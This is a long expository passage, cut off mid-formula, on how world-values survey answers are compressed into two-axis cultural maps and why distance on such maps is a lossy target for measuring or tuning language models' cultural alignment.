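# What low-dimensional value maps discard when used as alignment targets

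## How survey answers become points on a value map

A value map is a chart that sums up what people value on a few axes and shows countries, individuals or AI systems as points. Political scientists have drawn such maps from large international surveys since the 1990s. The best-known map places countries on two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. More recently, AI researchers have also placed language models on this map. They ask a model the survey's questions, convert its answers into coordinates with the same arithmetic that survey researchers use for people, and measure the straight-line distance from the model's point to a country's point. They treat a short distance as alignment with that country's values and a long one as cultural bias.

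In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) put ten survey questions to five of OpenAI's GPT models and defined cultural bias as distance on the map. The models landed closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Several later studies follow the same template. In this kind of work, an item is one survey question with its fixed response scale, and an answer profile is a respondent's full list of answers. The procedure reduces a profile of ten items to two numbers, so two respondents can disagree on several items and still share a point on the map.

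### The surveys

The World Values Survey (WVS) interviews representative national samples about religion, family, politics, trust and other topics, in repeated rounds called waves. It has covered 120 countries and territories that hold over 90 percent of the world's population. The European Values Study (EVS) asks many of the same questions in Europe. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who built the two-axis map, trace both programmes to a single European survey of 1981. The two groups then worked together on the waves around 1990 and 2000 (Inglehart and Welzel 2010, *Changing Mass Priorities*).

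Because the questions overlap, the data can be merged into one file, the Integrated Values Surveys. (There is also a *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset* (2020) for the latest wave alone.) Tao and colleagues used the merged data from 2005 to 2022. The WVS covered 95 countries and the EVS 47, with 30 in both, for a total of 112 countries and 393,536 individual responses. Five countries, including Egypt and Qatar, dropped out because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. A map made this way omits any country with no valid answers to one question, even if people there answered all the others.

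### Ten items, two axes

The Inglehart–Welzel map uses ten of the surveys' several hundred variables. *World Value Survey Data*, an undated guide to the variables, explains that five indicators are enough to reproduce each axis and that more would give the user too much detail. The table lists the ten variables, and its last column shows how strongly each correlates with its axis, ignoring sign, across 65 societies surveyed in the 1990s.

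| Axis | Item | Response scale | Correlation with axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional / secular-rational | Importance of God in one's life | 1 to 10 | 0.91 |
| | Autonomy index (qualities to teach children) | −2 to +2 | 0.88 |
| | Whether abortion is justifiable | 1 to 10 | 0.78 |
| | Pride in one's nationality | 1 to 4 | 0.78 |
| | Whether more respect for authority would be good | 1 to 3 | 0.72 |
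| Survival / self-expression | Postmaterialist index (goals for the country) | 1 to 3 | 0.86 |
| | Happiness | 1 to 4 | 0.81 |
| | Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 1 to 10 | 0.78 |
| | Whether one has signed or might sign a petition | 1 to 3 | 0.77 |
| | Whether most people can be trusted | 1 or 2 | 0.56 |

Some compression happens before anyone computes an axis, because two of the ten items are indices that combine several answers. The autonomy index contrasts "obedience" and "religious faith" with "independence" and "determination", all from a list of qualities that children might learn at home. For the postmaterialist index, respondents pick the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. Choosing the first two scores 1, choosing the last two scores 3, and each of the other four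 possible pairs scores 2. Someone who wants order and free speech therefore gets the same score as someone who wants low prices and more say in government.

The table also shows that similarly worded items can belong to different axes. The questions on abortion and homosexuality have the same form and the same ten-point scale, but national averages on abortion move with religion and national pride, while those on homosexuality move with happiness and postmaterialism. Some items also represent their axis better than others. The square of an item's correlation with its axis gives the share of variation they have in common, which is 83 percent for the importance of God and 31 percent for trust.

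Inglehart and Welzel tie each axis to a stage of economic development. The traditional/secular-rational axis follows the shift from farming to industry. People in agrarian societies stress religion, national pride, obedience and respect for authority, while those in industrial societies stress secularism and autonomy. The survival/self-expression axis follows the later shift to a service and knowledge economy, in which people who grew up taking survival for granted care less about order and economic security and more about participation, tolerance, trust and quality of life.

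The World Values Survey Association's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), which announces a recent edition, describes the axes a little differently, as the weight of religious doctrine in a society and as people's independence from obligations to kin. It also states the case for two axes in its strongest form, claiming that human belief systems "boil down to these two major dimensions" despite many nuanced differences. It describes countries' drift toward the upper right as moral progress. This matters when such a map is used as an alignment target, because its makers regard one corner as better than the others.

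### Principal components, factors and rotation

Two statistical methods can reduce ten survey items to two axes, and writers on value maps use the methods' names loosely. Both methods start from correlations between answers. If people who rate God as very important also tend to reject abortion, a single number can represent part of both answers.

In principal component analysis (PCA), the first component is the weighted sum of the items that varies most from respondent to respondent, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. The second is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Ten items yield ten components, which together reproduce every answer exactly, but the map-maker keeps only two.

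Factor analysis begins with a hypothesis about where answers come from. It treats each standardised answer as a sum,

answer = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + a part unique to the item,

in which the factors are hidden traits that several items share. Only what the items have in common informs the factors. The unique part takes in misreadings and passing moods, but it also takes in any settled conviction about abortion that has nothing to do with religion, nation or authority.

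PCA summarises the answers, while factor analysis offers an explanation of why they correlate. In both, a loading measures how strongly an item is tied to an axis. If the items are standardised and the axes uncorrelated, the loading is the correlation between the two. A conviction that shows up in only one item will be mostly absent from the map under either method, because PCA may leave it in a dropped component and factor analysis may treat it as unique to that item.

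"Variance explained" is the share of the items' total variance that the retained axes reproduce. Standardising gives each item a variance of one, so ten items have a total variance of ten. Tao and colleagues' two components explain 39 percent of this, or 3.9 units. Inglehart and Welzel report more than 70 percent for ten indicators. The two figures are compatible because Inglehart and Welzel's concerns differences between countries, while Tao and colleagues' concerns differences between individuals. Averaging over a national sample cancels most of the variation between individuals, and two axes can summarise what remains much better. It is hard to say which figure suits a language model, because it gives one set of answers, like a person, but Tao and colleagues instruct it to answer as "an average human being".

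The analyst's last choice is how to rotate the axes. Two components define a flat plane through the cloud of answers, and turning the axes within that plane does not change how much variance the plane explains. The usual method, varimax, turns them until each item loads heavily on one axis and lightly on the other, as far as the data allow, which makes the axes easier to name. "Secular-rational" and "self-expression" are therefore names for two convenient directions among many. Rich countries tend to score high on both, so an analyst could instead have run one axis diagonally from the lower left to the upper right and labelled it modernisation.

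### One country, from answers to a point

*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives the full calculation, following Tao and colleagues. The example below works through it for an imaginary country, using round numbers.

1. **Standardise.** From the country's average on each item, subtract the average of all respondents in the merged file and divide by their standard deviation, the typical spread of answers: z = (x − μ) / σ. Say the importance of God averages 7.5 worldwide with a standard deviation of 3, and this country averages 4.5. Its standardised answer is −1, one standard deviation toward the secular side. Turned so that secular answers count as positive, it is +1.0. Let abortion come out at 0.8, national pride at 0.5, and authority and autonomy at 0.6 each. On the other axis, let homosexuality be 1.0, trust 0.8,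 petitions 0.7, happiness 0.3 and postmaterialism 0.2.

2. **Weight and add.** The analysis supplies a weight for every item on each axis, twenty in all. Suppose that each item has a weight of 0.3 on its own axis and none on the other (real weights differ from item to item, and those on the other axis are rarely exactly zero). The secular answers add up to 3.5 and give a score of 1.05. The self-expression answers add up to 3.0 and give 0.90.

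3. **Rescale and plot.** Fixed formulas stretch the scores to fit the published map. The horizontal position is 1.81 × 0.90 + 0.38 = 2.01, and the vertical position is 1.61 × 1.05 − 0.01 = 1.68.

Tao and colleagues first score each respondent, using survey weights that correct for over- and under-sampled groups, and then average the scores by country and year. With complete data, averaging first would give the same result, because every step only involves adding and multiplying by constants. A model's answers go through the same steps, using the averages, spreads and weights from the human data.

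If the importance of God in the imaginary country rises from 4.5 to 6.9, its secular score falls from 1.0 to 0.2. If acceptance of abortion also rises from 0.8 to 1.6, the increase offsets that fall and the sum is still 3.5. The country has become much more religious and much more accepting of abortion, but its point on the map has not moved. The part of an answer profile that can change without moving the point is the residual, and the mathematics of projection gives an exact formula for it.

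Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, list the positions of 64 societies around 2000. Sweden scored 2.22 on self-expression values and 1.60 on secular-rational values, the United States 1.64 and −0.53, and Canada 1.78 and −0.18. The straight-line distance on the map from the United States is 0.38 to Canada and 2.21 to Sweden.

South Africa and the Philippines were only 0.10 apart. The same article used earlier surveys and a trend to forecast how many people in each country would agree, in 2005–2006, that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. It expected 32 percent of South Africans and 67 percent of Filipinos to agree. That question was not among the ten items, so their selection excluded this difference before any projection took place.

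A public that answered every item at the midpoint of its scale would land well above the centre of the map. Inglehart and Welzel's text and chart put it at 1.48 on the vertical axis and −0.09 on the horizontal, though one of their tables appears to swap the two numbers. Most publics answer on the traditional side of the midpoint, so a respondent with no leanings looks strongly secular. South Korea would be the nearest of the listed societies, about half a unit away. A language model that gave the middle answer to every question would acquire a cultural profile in the same way.

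How the map is built can also shift the points. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, fit their components to the averages of 88 countries, while Tao and colleagues and Eren and colleagues fit theirs to individual respondents, but they use the same rescaling constants. Country averages spread less than individuals do, so a given answer lies more standard deviations from the mean in their version. Coordinates from the two versions are therefore not safely interchangeable, even though the axes have the same names. The overall map of countries seems robust to such choices, since Inglehart and Welzel report that later work with a twelve-item index for the survival axis produces a very similar map.

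### Schwartz, moral foundations and Hofstede

Other schemes divide values differently, and their points do not always stand for the same kind of thing.

The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values, such as security, achievement, benevolence and self-direction, and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict, so a person who values tradition highly usually values stimulation less. Two axes summarise the circle, one running from openness to change to conservation and the other from self-enhancement to concern for others. Each point in this scheme normally represents a person. To compare nations, Schwartz uses a separate set of seven orientations. Inglehart and Welzel observe that these sort 76 countries into groups much like those they found themselves, even though the questions and kinds of sample differed.

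*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises moral foundations theory as the view that moral judgements arise from psychological foundations, which cultures develop into distinct moral values. The standard questionnaire measures five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A later version splits fairness into equality and proportionality, making six. Each foundation is an axis, and each point again represents a person, although researchers often average the scores for a country or a political group.

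Geert Hofstede's six dimensions describe only nations. They are acceptance of unequal power, individualism, masculinity (how far a society divides roles by gender), avoidance of uncertainty, long-term orientation and indulgence. *Is gender-based violence a confluence of culture?* measures the cultural distance between two countries as the straight-line distance between their sets of six scores. *Cultural similarity and impartiality on voting bias*, a study of votes for FIFA's best male player, gives each voter and footballer the scores of their nation and measures the distance between them. This treats national scores as descriptions of individuals, so all voters of one nationality have identical values.

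### Description, score and target

What the map leaves out matters more for some uses than for others. The World Values Survey Association publishes it to show roughly how countries compare, and anyone who wants to know what Swedes or Jordanians think about a particular question can still look up the answers behind each point. But QoG, a data catalogue at the University of Gothenburg, lists the traditional/secular position as a ready-made variable, so a researcher can use the axis without looking at the ten items behind it.

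Evaluators can use distance on the map as a score, either to rank models or to measure how far a model is from a population. Tao and colleagues use it this way. So do Nguyen and Ahmad, who question twelve models, place ten on the map (the other two refused to answer some items) and test whether the coordinates change when the prompt does. Because the map can omit disagreements, two models with different answers can get the same score. But scoring does not change either model, and an evaluator can publish the separate answers next to the score.

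An alignment target is the quantity that a developer tries to make a model match. Eren and colleagues use the value map as a target by running DSPy, a framework that searches automatically for better prompts, to find prompts that reduce the distance between a model's point and a country's. The search doesn't separately reward the right answer on abortion, and it doesn't penalize a wrong one if an error on another item cancels it in the weighted sum. A prompt can also change anything about the model's answers that the map leaves out without affecting the distance.

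Tao and colleagues recommend that developers monitor map distance and test whether telling a model to answer as a person from a given country reduces it. A developer who tries several such instructions and keeps the one with the shortest distance has turned the score into a target, which is easy to do without noticing. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the survey questions with written scenarios, which may well be closer to what users ask of a model, but it converts the model's answer probabilities back to the ten survey scales and then into the same two coordinates on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

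## What the mathematics says a projection loses

Mathematicians call the step from an answer profile to a point on a value map a projection, because it resembles a solid object casting a flat shadow. School geometry is enough to calculate how much of the disagreement between two profiles a projection leaves out.

### Map distance and residual distance

Subtracting one profile of ten standardised answers from another, item by item, gives a list of ten differences, d. The answer-level distance between the profiles is the length of d, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

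Each axis of the map is a list of ten weights, a₁ or a₂. Assume for now that each axis has length one, so that its squared weights add up to 1, and that the axes are perpendicular, so that multiplying their weights item by item and adding the products gives 0. The gap between the two profiles along each axis is then

m₁ = a₁ · d and m₂ = a₂ · d,

where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". The map shows the part p = m₁a₁ + m₂a₂. What remains, r = d − p, is the difference between the two residuals.

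This remainder is perpendicular to both axes. For axis 1,

a₁ · r = a₁ · d − m₁(a₁ · a₁) − m₂(a₁ · a₂) = m₁ − m₁ − 0 = 0,

and axis 2 works the same way. Since p consists only of multiples of the axes, p · r is also zero, and the middle term drops out when we square d:

|d|² = |p|² + 2(p · r) + |r|² = m₁² + m₂² + |r|².

In words, squared answer-level distance equals squared map distance plus squared residual distance.

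Map distance can therefore never exceed answer-level distance. Two profiles that are far apart on the map must differ, but closeness on the map shows only that their weighted sums are close, because the residual can be as large as the response scales allow. The map therefore can't establish agreement, which is what alignment research needs to do.

Keeping a point fixed puts two conditions on the ten differences, m₁ = 0 and m₂ = 0. That leaves eight independent directions in which answers can change without moving the point. Someone could change eight answers almost freely and then solve for the two that compensate. Response scales limit this slightly, because a single respondent either trusts most people or doesn't, so exact cancellation may be impossible. Averages over many people or prompts can take almost any value in between.

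A smaller example uses four standardised items: secular answers on the importance of God (z₁), acceptance of abortion (z₂), happiness (z₃) and trust (z₄). Axis 1 is (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and axis 2 is (z₃ + z₄)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives each axis length one. The target population scores zero on all four items. Model M is much less religious than the target and much less accepting of abortion. Model N is slightly more secular than the target on both questions.

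| Model | Answers | Position on map | Map distance | Residual distance | Answer-level distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| N | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

Model M matches the target perfectly on the map and model N does not, but when the models are compared by their answers, M is three times as far from the target as N.

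### What "70 percent of the variance" covers

Defenders of the two-axis map can reply that M is a contrived case, since two axes account for more than 70 percent of the variance between countries. *Cultures as networks of cultural traits* (De Benedictis, Rondinelli and Vinciotti, 2020) rebuilt the map from 54 countries' average answers to the same ten items and found that the two axes accounted for 71 percent of the variance.

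The percentage of variance that the axes keep is also the percentage of the average squared distance between countries that they keep. For any set of numbers, the average squared difference between two of them is twice their variance. Ten standardised items have a total variance of ten, so the average squared distance between two countries' answers is 20. Axes that keep 70 percent of the variance keep 14 of that 20 and lose 6, or 30 percent.

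The loss is a larger share of plain distance than of squared distance. The typical residual distance is √6, or 2.45, more than half the typical answer-level distance of √20, or 4.47. For individuals, where Tao and colleagues' axes keep 39 percent, the residual distance is 3.49 out of 4.47.

These are averages over all pairs of countries, so one pair may lose almost nothing while another loses nearly everything. But for describing countries, PCA does guarantee that no other two axes would give a smaller average loss on those countries' answers to those items.

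The choice of items inflates this figure, though. Inglehart and Welzel report that in the analysis of the 1990 surveys, which covered 43 societies and dozens of variables, the two dimensions explained "over half" of the cross-national variance. The ten indicators do better partly because they were chosen for tracking the axes well. A map that keeps 70 percent of the variance in those ten probably keeps a good deal less of the variance in everything the surveys measure.

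The percentage of variance explained describes how countries differ, so it doesn't guarantee that the map preserves differences between a language model and its target. The four-item example shows this if we assume that, across countries, secular answers on God correlate at 0.9 with acceptance of abortion, happiness and trust correlate just as strongly, and there are no other correlations. Each axis then has a variance of 1.9, and together they explain 3.8 of 4 units, or 95 percent. The direction (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which contrasts God with abortion, has a variance of only 0.1, and PCA drops it because countries barely differ along it. M lies 2.12 units out in that direction, nearly seven standard deviations from the average country. The map therefore loses the entire difference between M and its target, even though it keeps 95 percent of the variance between countries.

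The same thing happens with physical objects. *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) describes a fictional researcher, Tom Swift, who measures 63 solid metal boxes. Surface area and volume correlate at 0.969 across these boxes, so either measure can roughly stand in for the other within this set. But a thin metal sheet can have the same surface area as a cube and far less volume, and a researcher who had recorded only surface area would miss the difference.

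There are signs that real language models combine answers in ways that countries don't. Nguyen and Ahmad found two small models from the Chinese Qwen family at 3.77 and 3.96 on the secular axis, above the top of the chart on which they plot 88 countries. These positions make it hard to assume that the models' answers are related to each other as a country's are, but they don't measure the models' residuals. An evaluator can compute the length of a model's residual without extra data and compare it with the countries' residuals. If the model's residual is longer than any country's, the percentage of variance explained doesn't indicate what the map has left out.

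### Stretching and weighting the axes

The formula for squared distances assumed perpendicular axes of length one, and published maps depart from this in several ways. Statistical software commonly standardises the component scores so that each has a variance of one. If the first component originally had a variance of 5 and the second a variance of 2, standardising divides gaps along the first by 2.24 and gaps along the second by 1.41. Differences on the second then count for more, relative to the first, than they did among the answers. If the analyst also rotates the standardised scores, the two lists of item weights generally stop being perpendicular. With these changes, squared map distance and squared residual distance no longer add up to squared answer-level distance.

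Tao and colleagues then stretch the map to fit the published chart, multiplying self-expression by 1.81 and secularism by 1.61. (They also add constants, which move every point equally and so don't affect distances.) Because distances use squares, a one-unit gap in self-expression now adds 26 percent more to the squared distance than a one-unit gap in secularism. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model misses a country by 1.00 on self-expression only, and another misses it by 1.10 on secularism only. Before the stretch, the first model is closer. Afterwards, the distances are 1.81 and 1.77, and the second is closer. The multipliers are there to reproduce the chart, and nobody seems to have argued that errors about self-expression are 26 percent worse.

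Equal weights avoid some of these problems, but the weight a topic gets then depends on how finely its questions are divided. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compute each axis as the plain average of its standardised components, so that the same transparent calculation applies to survey respondents and models. They count the four child-rearing qualities in the autonomy index separately, which turns ten indicators into thirteen components. If all four stay on the traditional/secular axis, where the index was, they make up half of its eight components. If the index were counted as one item, child-rearing would have a fifth of the weight.

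Averaging also shrinks distances. In the four-item example, replacing (z₁ + z₂)/√2 with (z₁ + z₂)/2 cuts N's map distance from 0.71 to 0.50, even though its answers stay the same. On the map that Daryani and colleagues use, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre, while on the published map Sweden is 2.7 units from the centre. An error of 0.4 would be minor on the published map, but on theirs it would be as large as the typical country's distance from the world average. Dividing each distance by the average distance between countries on the same map would make such results easier to compare.

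Neither rescaling an axis nor reweighting the items within it recovers what the projection lost. Rescaling leaves the same eight directions hidden, because they project to zero and 1.81 times zero is still zero, while reweighting hides a different set of eight.

### Objections to the axes themselves

So far the axes have been taken as given. A long line of criticism concerns where they come from.

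Armstrong's story of Tom Swift and the boxes satirises researchers who rely on factor analysis to produce their theories. Swift takes eleven measurements of each box. Five of them (length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound) contain all the information, and the other six, such as weight, can be calculated from these by adding and multiplying. Swift applies the usual rules of the time and gets three factors, which explain 90.7 percent of the variance. He calls them compactness, intensity and shortness. Then he adds properties of the metals, such as hardness and boiling point, and gets five factors, which he names impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. The factors changed because the measurements did, even though the boxes were the same. Armstrong found that keeping four factors in the original data would have produced something close to thickness, length,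 width and intensity, but Swift had no theory that would have given him a reason to prefer that solution.

Preacher and MacCallum answered that the fault lies with a default procedure nicknamed Little Jiffy, which combines principal components, a mechanical rule for how many to keep, and varimax rotation. They urged researchers to make each decision deliberately. The cultural map uses two of these three ingredients. But Inglehart and Welzel had a theory of modernisation to test the axes against, and they report the same two dimensions in the surveys of 1990, 1995–1998 and 2000–2001, even after 23 more countries joined. This is much stronger support than Swift had for his factors. It shows that the axes are stable when researchers ask similar questions, but not what would happen with a different questionnaire.

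The choice of rotation can also greatly change what an axis means. In De Benedictis and colleagues' reconstruction, the axis they call survival versus self-expression involves the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and the autonomy index. Inglehart and Welzel use these same five items for the *other* axis. The difference is probably because an unrotated first component captures as much variance as possible, and most of the ten items rise and fall together across countries. Rotation alone does not change the distance between two points, but it matters when a researcher reports axes separately, stretches them by different amounts, or tells a developer that a model is "too secular".

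Another problem with factor scores is that the answers don't determine them. The factor model derives a respondent's ten answers from two factors and ten unique parts, so there are twelve unknowns but only ten known numbers. How much this matters depends on how well the answers predict the factor. Five items that correlate at 0.30 with one another, for example, predict 68 percent of the factor's variance. Reversing the sign of the unpredictable part, which accounts for the other 32 percent, gives a new factor that satisfies the model's equations equally well but correlates with the original at only 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. Principal components don't have this problem because each score is a weighted sum of the answers, but this also means that a component is defined only by the items in it.

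Finally, a factor need not correspond to anything that causes the answers. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) describes three studies in which Andrew Maul (2017) gave people meaningless questionnaires. In one, Maul took a scale about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with the made-up word "gavagai". Another used scrambled Latin, and the third had items consisting only of a number. By the standards of the field, these questionnaires were excellent. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of items, was between 0.91 and 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. For the Latin and number-only items, a single factor explained 92 and 98 percent, respectively, of the variance that the items shared.

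Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, replied that Maul's result is less damning than it looks. His items were interchangeable, and people who answer near-identical questions similarly will always produce high consistency, whatever they think the questions mean. A random selection of different items would be less consistent. This reply helps defend the cultural map, whose items range from petitions to happiness, because it is hard to see how a habit of repeating answers could make such different items correlate across countries.

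Arias et al. then tested their own nonsense scale, made of invented adjectives, on 548 people. A single-factor model fitted almost perfectly. A closer analysis found three kinds of respondent rather than a scale: those who chose the middle, those who disagreed, and those who answered more or less at random. Factor analysis had arranged these types along a line, and it could in principle do something similar with countries if they fell into a few clusters. Inglehart and Welzel's evidence counts against this for the self-expression axis, since nearly all rich countries have moved gradually along it over recent decades.

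The cause of the answers matters more for models. If one underlying disposition produced all five answers on an axis, matching the axis would roughly match the separate answers too. A language model that learned from human writing may well have absorbed the human correlations. But using map distance as a target assumes this without testing it, and a model can reach the right coordinate without any such disposition.

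### How much of the residual is noise

The main argument for compression is that single answers are unreliable. People misread questions, guess, or answer according to their mood. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that Jenke and King found that 23 percent of survey answers flip and that better-written questions don't reduce this share. If that is right, averaging over several items is one of the few remedies.

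The gain is easy to calculate. Suppose that 30 percent of the variance in each answer reflects a trait that all the items share, and that the other 70 percent is independent from item to item. Averaging five items leaves the shared part at 0.30 and divides the rest by five, to 0.14. The shared trait now makes up 0.30/0.44, or 68 percent, of the variance. In general, k items with single-item reliability ρ have a combined reliability of

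kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. Ten such items would reach 81 percent.

Political surveys support this. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged many questions on the same broad area, such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy, which removed much of the measurement error. As the number of items grew, people's positions became steadily more stable and could approach the stability of party identification. The averaged positions also explained presidential votes much better than single answers did, which suggests that averages capture something single answers miss.

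Noise is also a genuine problem for answer-level distance. Suppose that 45 percent of the variance in each of ten items is noise, and interview the same person twice. The two profiles will typically be 3.0 units apart, although the person's views haven't changed, while two strangers are 4.47 apart. With two perpendicular axes of length one that keep 39 percent of the variance, the same person's two points are only 1.34 apart, and two strangers are 2.79 apart. The noise has fallen from about two-thirds of the typical distance to about half. (Evaluators who know how noisy the items are can instead subtract the expected noise from the squared answer-level distance, and so keep all ten items.)

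But the Spearman–Brown formula treats everything the items don't share as noise, including settled convictions about a single issue. Researchers have to ask the same people the same questions again to tell convictions from misreadings.

Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan did this in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, using an American survey from January and February 2014. The 1,137 respondents answered questions about policies such as taxes, immigration and gun control, and 513 of them answered again some weeks later. On average, a single left–right axis accounted for 14 percent of the variation in opinion, stable views that the axis couldn't predict for 42 percent, and instability for 45 percent. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) About half of what a one-axis map would discard was therefore real opinion. Adding a second axis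 raised the ideological share to 24 percent and left instability unchanged, so real opinion still made up about two-fifths of what a two-axis map would discard.

The mixture varies by issue. Views on marijuana and immigration were fairly stable but almost impossible to predict from a person's other positions, so discarding them loses genuine disagreement. Answers about unions were unstable and unrelated to the axis, so discarding them loses little. People who knew more about politics gave answers that were more stable and followed the axis more closely. These estimates are limited because two interviews can't distinguish noise from a real change of mind, and because policy opinions may be less stable than basic values. Still, the stable but unpredictable opinions seem to matter outside the survey. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026), a book based on repeated interviews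 in Britain, finds that such opinions are widespread and significantly shape political choices.

The noise argument is much weaker for national averages. The World Values Survey interviews at least 1,000 people in each country, and two independent random samples of that size from the same public would typically differ by only about 0.14 units over all ten standardised items. (A national average can also hide a divided population, which is a separate problem.) Inglehart and Welzel also report how well countries' scores in one wave predict their scores in the next. The correlation averages 0.88 for the ten individual items and is 0.95 and 0.92 for the two axes, so combining the items adds some stability to scores that were already stable.

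These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the countries' residual persists from wave to wave. If 88 percent of the variance in each indicator persists, noise and real change together make up 1.2 of the ten units of variance. The two axes discard about 3 units, so even if all 1.2 units were in the discarded part, the remaining 1.8, or 60 percent of the residual, would be lasting differences between countries. The estimate combines figures from different sets of countries, and some of the lasting differences could come from translation or from people in different countries understanding a question differently. Still, these numbers make it hard to argue that the residual is mostly noise.

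Language models are different because a researcher can easily ask a model the same question hundreds of times. Averaging over repetitions and rewordings reduces the noise in each answer without combining questions on different topics, such as God and abortion. Combining items may not help much anyway, since the Spearman–Brown formula holds only if errors are independent across items. A prompt can push many answers the same way, and adding up the items preserves that shared error. Nguyen and Ahmad found that a friendly or combative tone tended to move models toward the secular and self-expression ends of the axes, in one case by 2.4 map units.

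## National averages and the disagreements inside countries

A country's point on the Inglehart–Welzel map is an average over a thousand or more people, who may differ from one another far more than their average differs from a neighbouring country's. To measure this, statisticians split the total variance of an answer into the variance between national averages and the average variance within countries. If the within-country part is 80 percent of the total, differences between countries account for the other 20. Researchers disagree sharply about how large each part is, and the split affects whom a model serves when a developer aligns it to a country's point.

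### How much countries account for

Schwartz's own research gives little support to the idea that nations hold distinct sets of values. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed three datasets, each with a different measure of values: responses to Schwartz's value survey from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey data from 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Values to do with autonomy, competence and close ties to others ranked high almost everywhere. Only conformity appeared to be valued similarly by people within a country but differently across countries.

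Fischer and Schwartz tested whether countries look more alike than they are because people judge themselves against their neighbours, so that someone in a very devout country might report being only moderately religious. They also tested for national habits in using response scales, and ruled out both explanations.

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, reached a similar conclusion from 558 studies that used four of Hofstede's dimensions: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, masculinity and avoidance of uncertainty. They grouped the results into 32 countries and regions and found that about 80 percent of the variance lay within those groups and 16 to 21 percent lay between them.

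The figure of about 80 percent is based on averages of whole samples, such as groups of students or managers, so it leaves out disagreement among the people in each sample. Including that disagreement would lower the countries' share of the variation. Hofstede's own figure for individual survey answers, which Taras and colleagues cite, is 4.2 percent. Other features of the analysis make the countries' share look smaller than it is. The samples come from different decades and from unrepresentative groups, which adds to the variation within a country. The analysis also standardises scores separately for each questionnaire, which would remove some real national differences if researchers in different countries preferred different questionnaires. The 80 percent is best read as a rough figure for differences between groups of people in the same country.

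The broadest evidence comes from *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025), which analyzed 243 questions from the latest wave of the World Values Survey, using 87,882 respondents in 59 countries. Differences between countries accounted for an average of 31 percent of the disagreement on questions about sexuality, 26 percent for religion, 17 percent each for corruption and migration, 13 percent for the economy, and 9 percent for science and technology. The paper classes any share above 15 percent as high, so a value can count as highly cultural even when more than four-fifths of the disagreement is between people in the same country. No share reached 50 percent, even in the domains where countries differed most.

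These shares also depend on which countries are in the sample. When Palikot and colleagues added European Values Study data, bringing the total to 88 countries, the new results correlated with the original ones at only 0.60.

### Why the oval looks small

Inglehart and Welzel say that differences between countries "dwarf" those within them. An oval in the corner of their 2010 map shows the average standard deviation within a country on each axis, and they point out that it covers a tiny fraction of the chart. They also note that most nationalities are at least one or two standard deviations from the Italians, who are at the centre of the map.

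The oval makes populations look more compact than they are. Even if it extends a full standard deviation from its centre in every direction, it would contain only 39 percent of a population with a bell-shaped distribution. Holding 95 percent would take an oval with six times the area. Two countries' populations also overlap considerably when their averages are one standard deviation apart. If we pick one person at random from each country, the person from the lower-scoring country will have the higher score 24 percent of the time. With a gap of two standard deviations, this still happens 8 percent of the time.

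We can convert the distances from Italy into shares of variance if we assume that people within each country have a standard deviation of 1 on both axes, for a total within-country variance of 2. If countries typically lie one unit from the centre, the variance between them is 1, or a third of the total of 3. If they typically lie two units away, it is 4, or two-thirds of the total of 6. Inglehart and Welzel's description therefore implies that differences between countries account for a much larger share of the variance than Taras and colleagues found, but at least a third is still within countries.

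One explanation for the remaining gap is that the map uses the questions on which countries differ most. Inglehart and Welzel partly confirm this. They say that most attitudes in surveys are too transient to serve as indicators of a society, and that their claim covers only attitudes linked to modernisation. In their main example, the share of people who call God very important ranges from 98 percent in some countries to 3 percent in others. Palikot and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since they found the largest national differences on religion and sexuality, which supply some of the map's most prominent items.

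But the choice of items can't be the whole explanation. The map also includes the autonomy index, which comes from questions about children's qualities. Countries account for less than 10 percent of the variance in those questions, and for an average of 11 percent in questions about trust. Even on the item about God, countries would account for only 30 percent. Suppose that the national percentages are spread evenly between 3 and 98. Their variance is then 0.95²/12, or 0.075, while the variance among all individuals is 0.25. Countries differ about as much as they could on this item, but in most of them a large minority disagrees with the majority.

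The rest of the explanation is that Inglehart and Welzel compare combined scores, while the low figures mostly concern separate answers or narrower scales. Adding items together favours differences between countries, because national averages on the items of an axis rise and fall together much more than individuals' answers do. Suppose that countries account for 20 percent of the variance in each of five items, that the national averages correlate at 0.6, and that answers within a country correlate at 0.15. Averaging k items multiplies a variance by

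(1 + (k − 1)r) / k,

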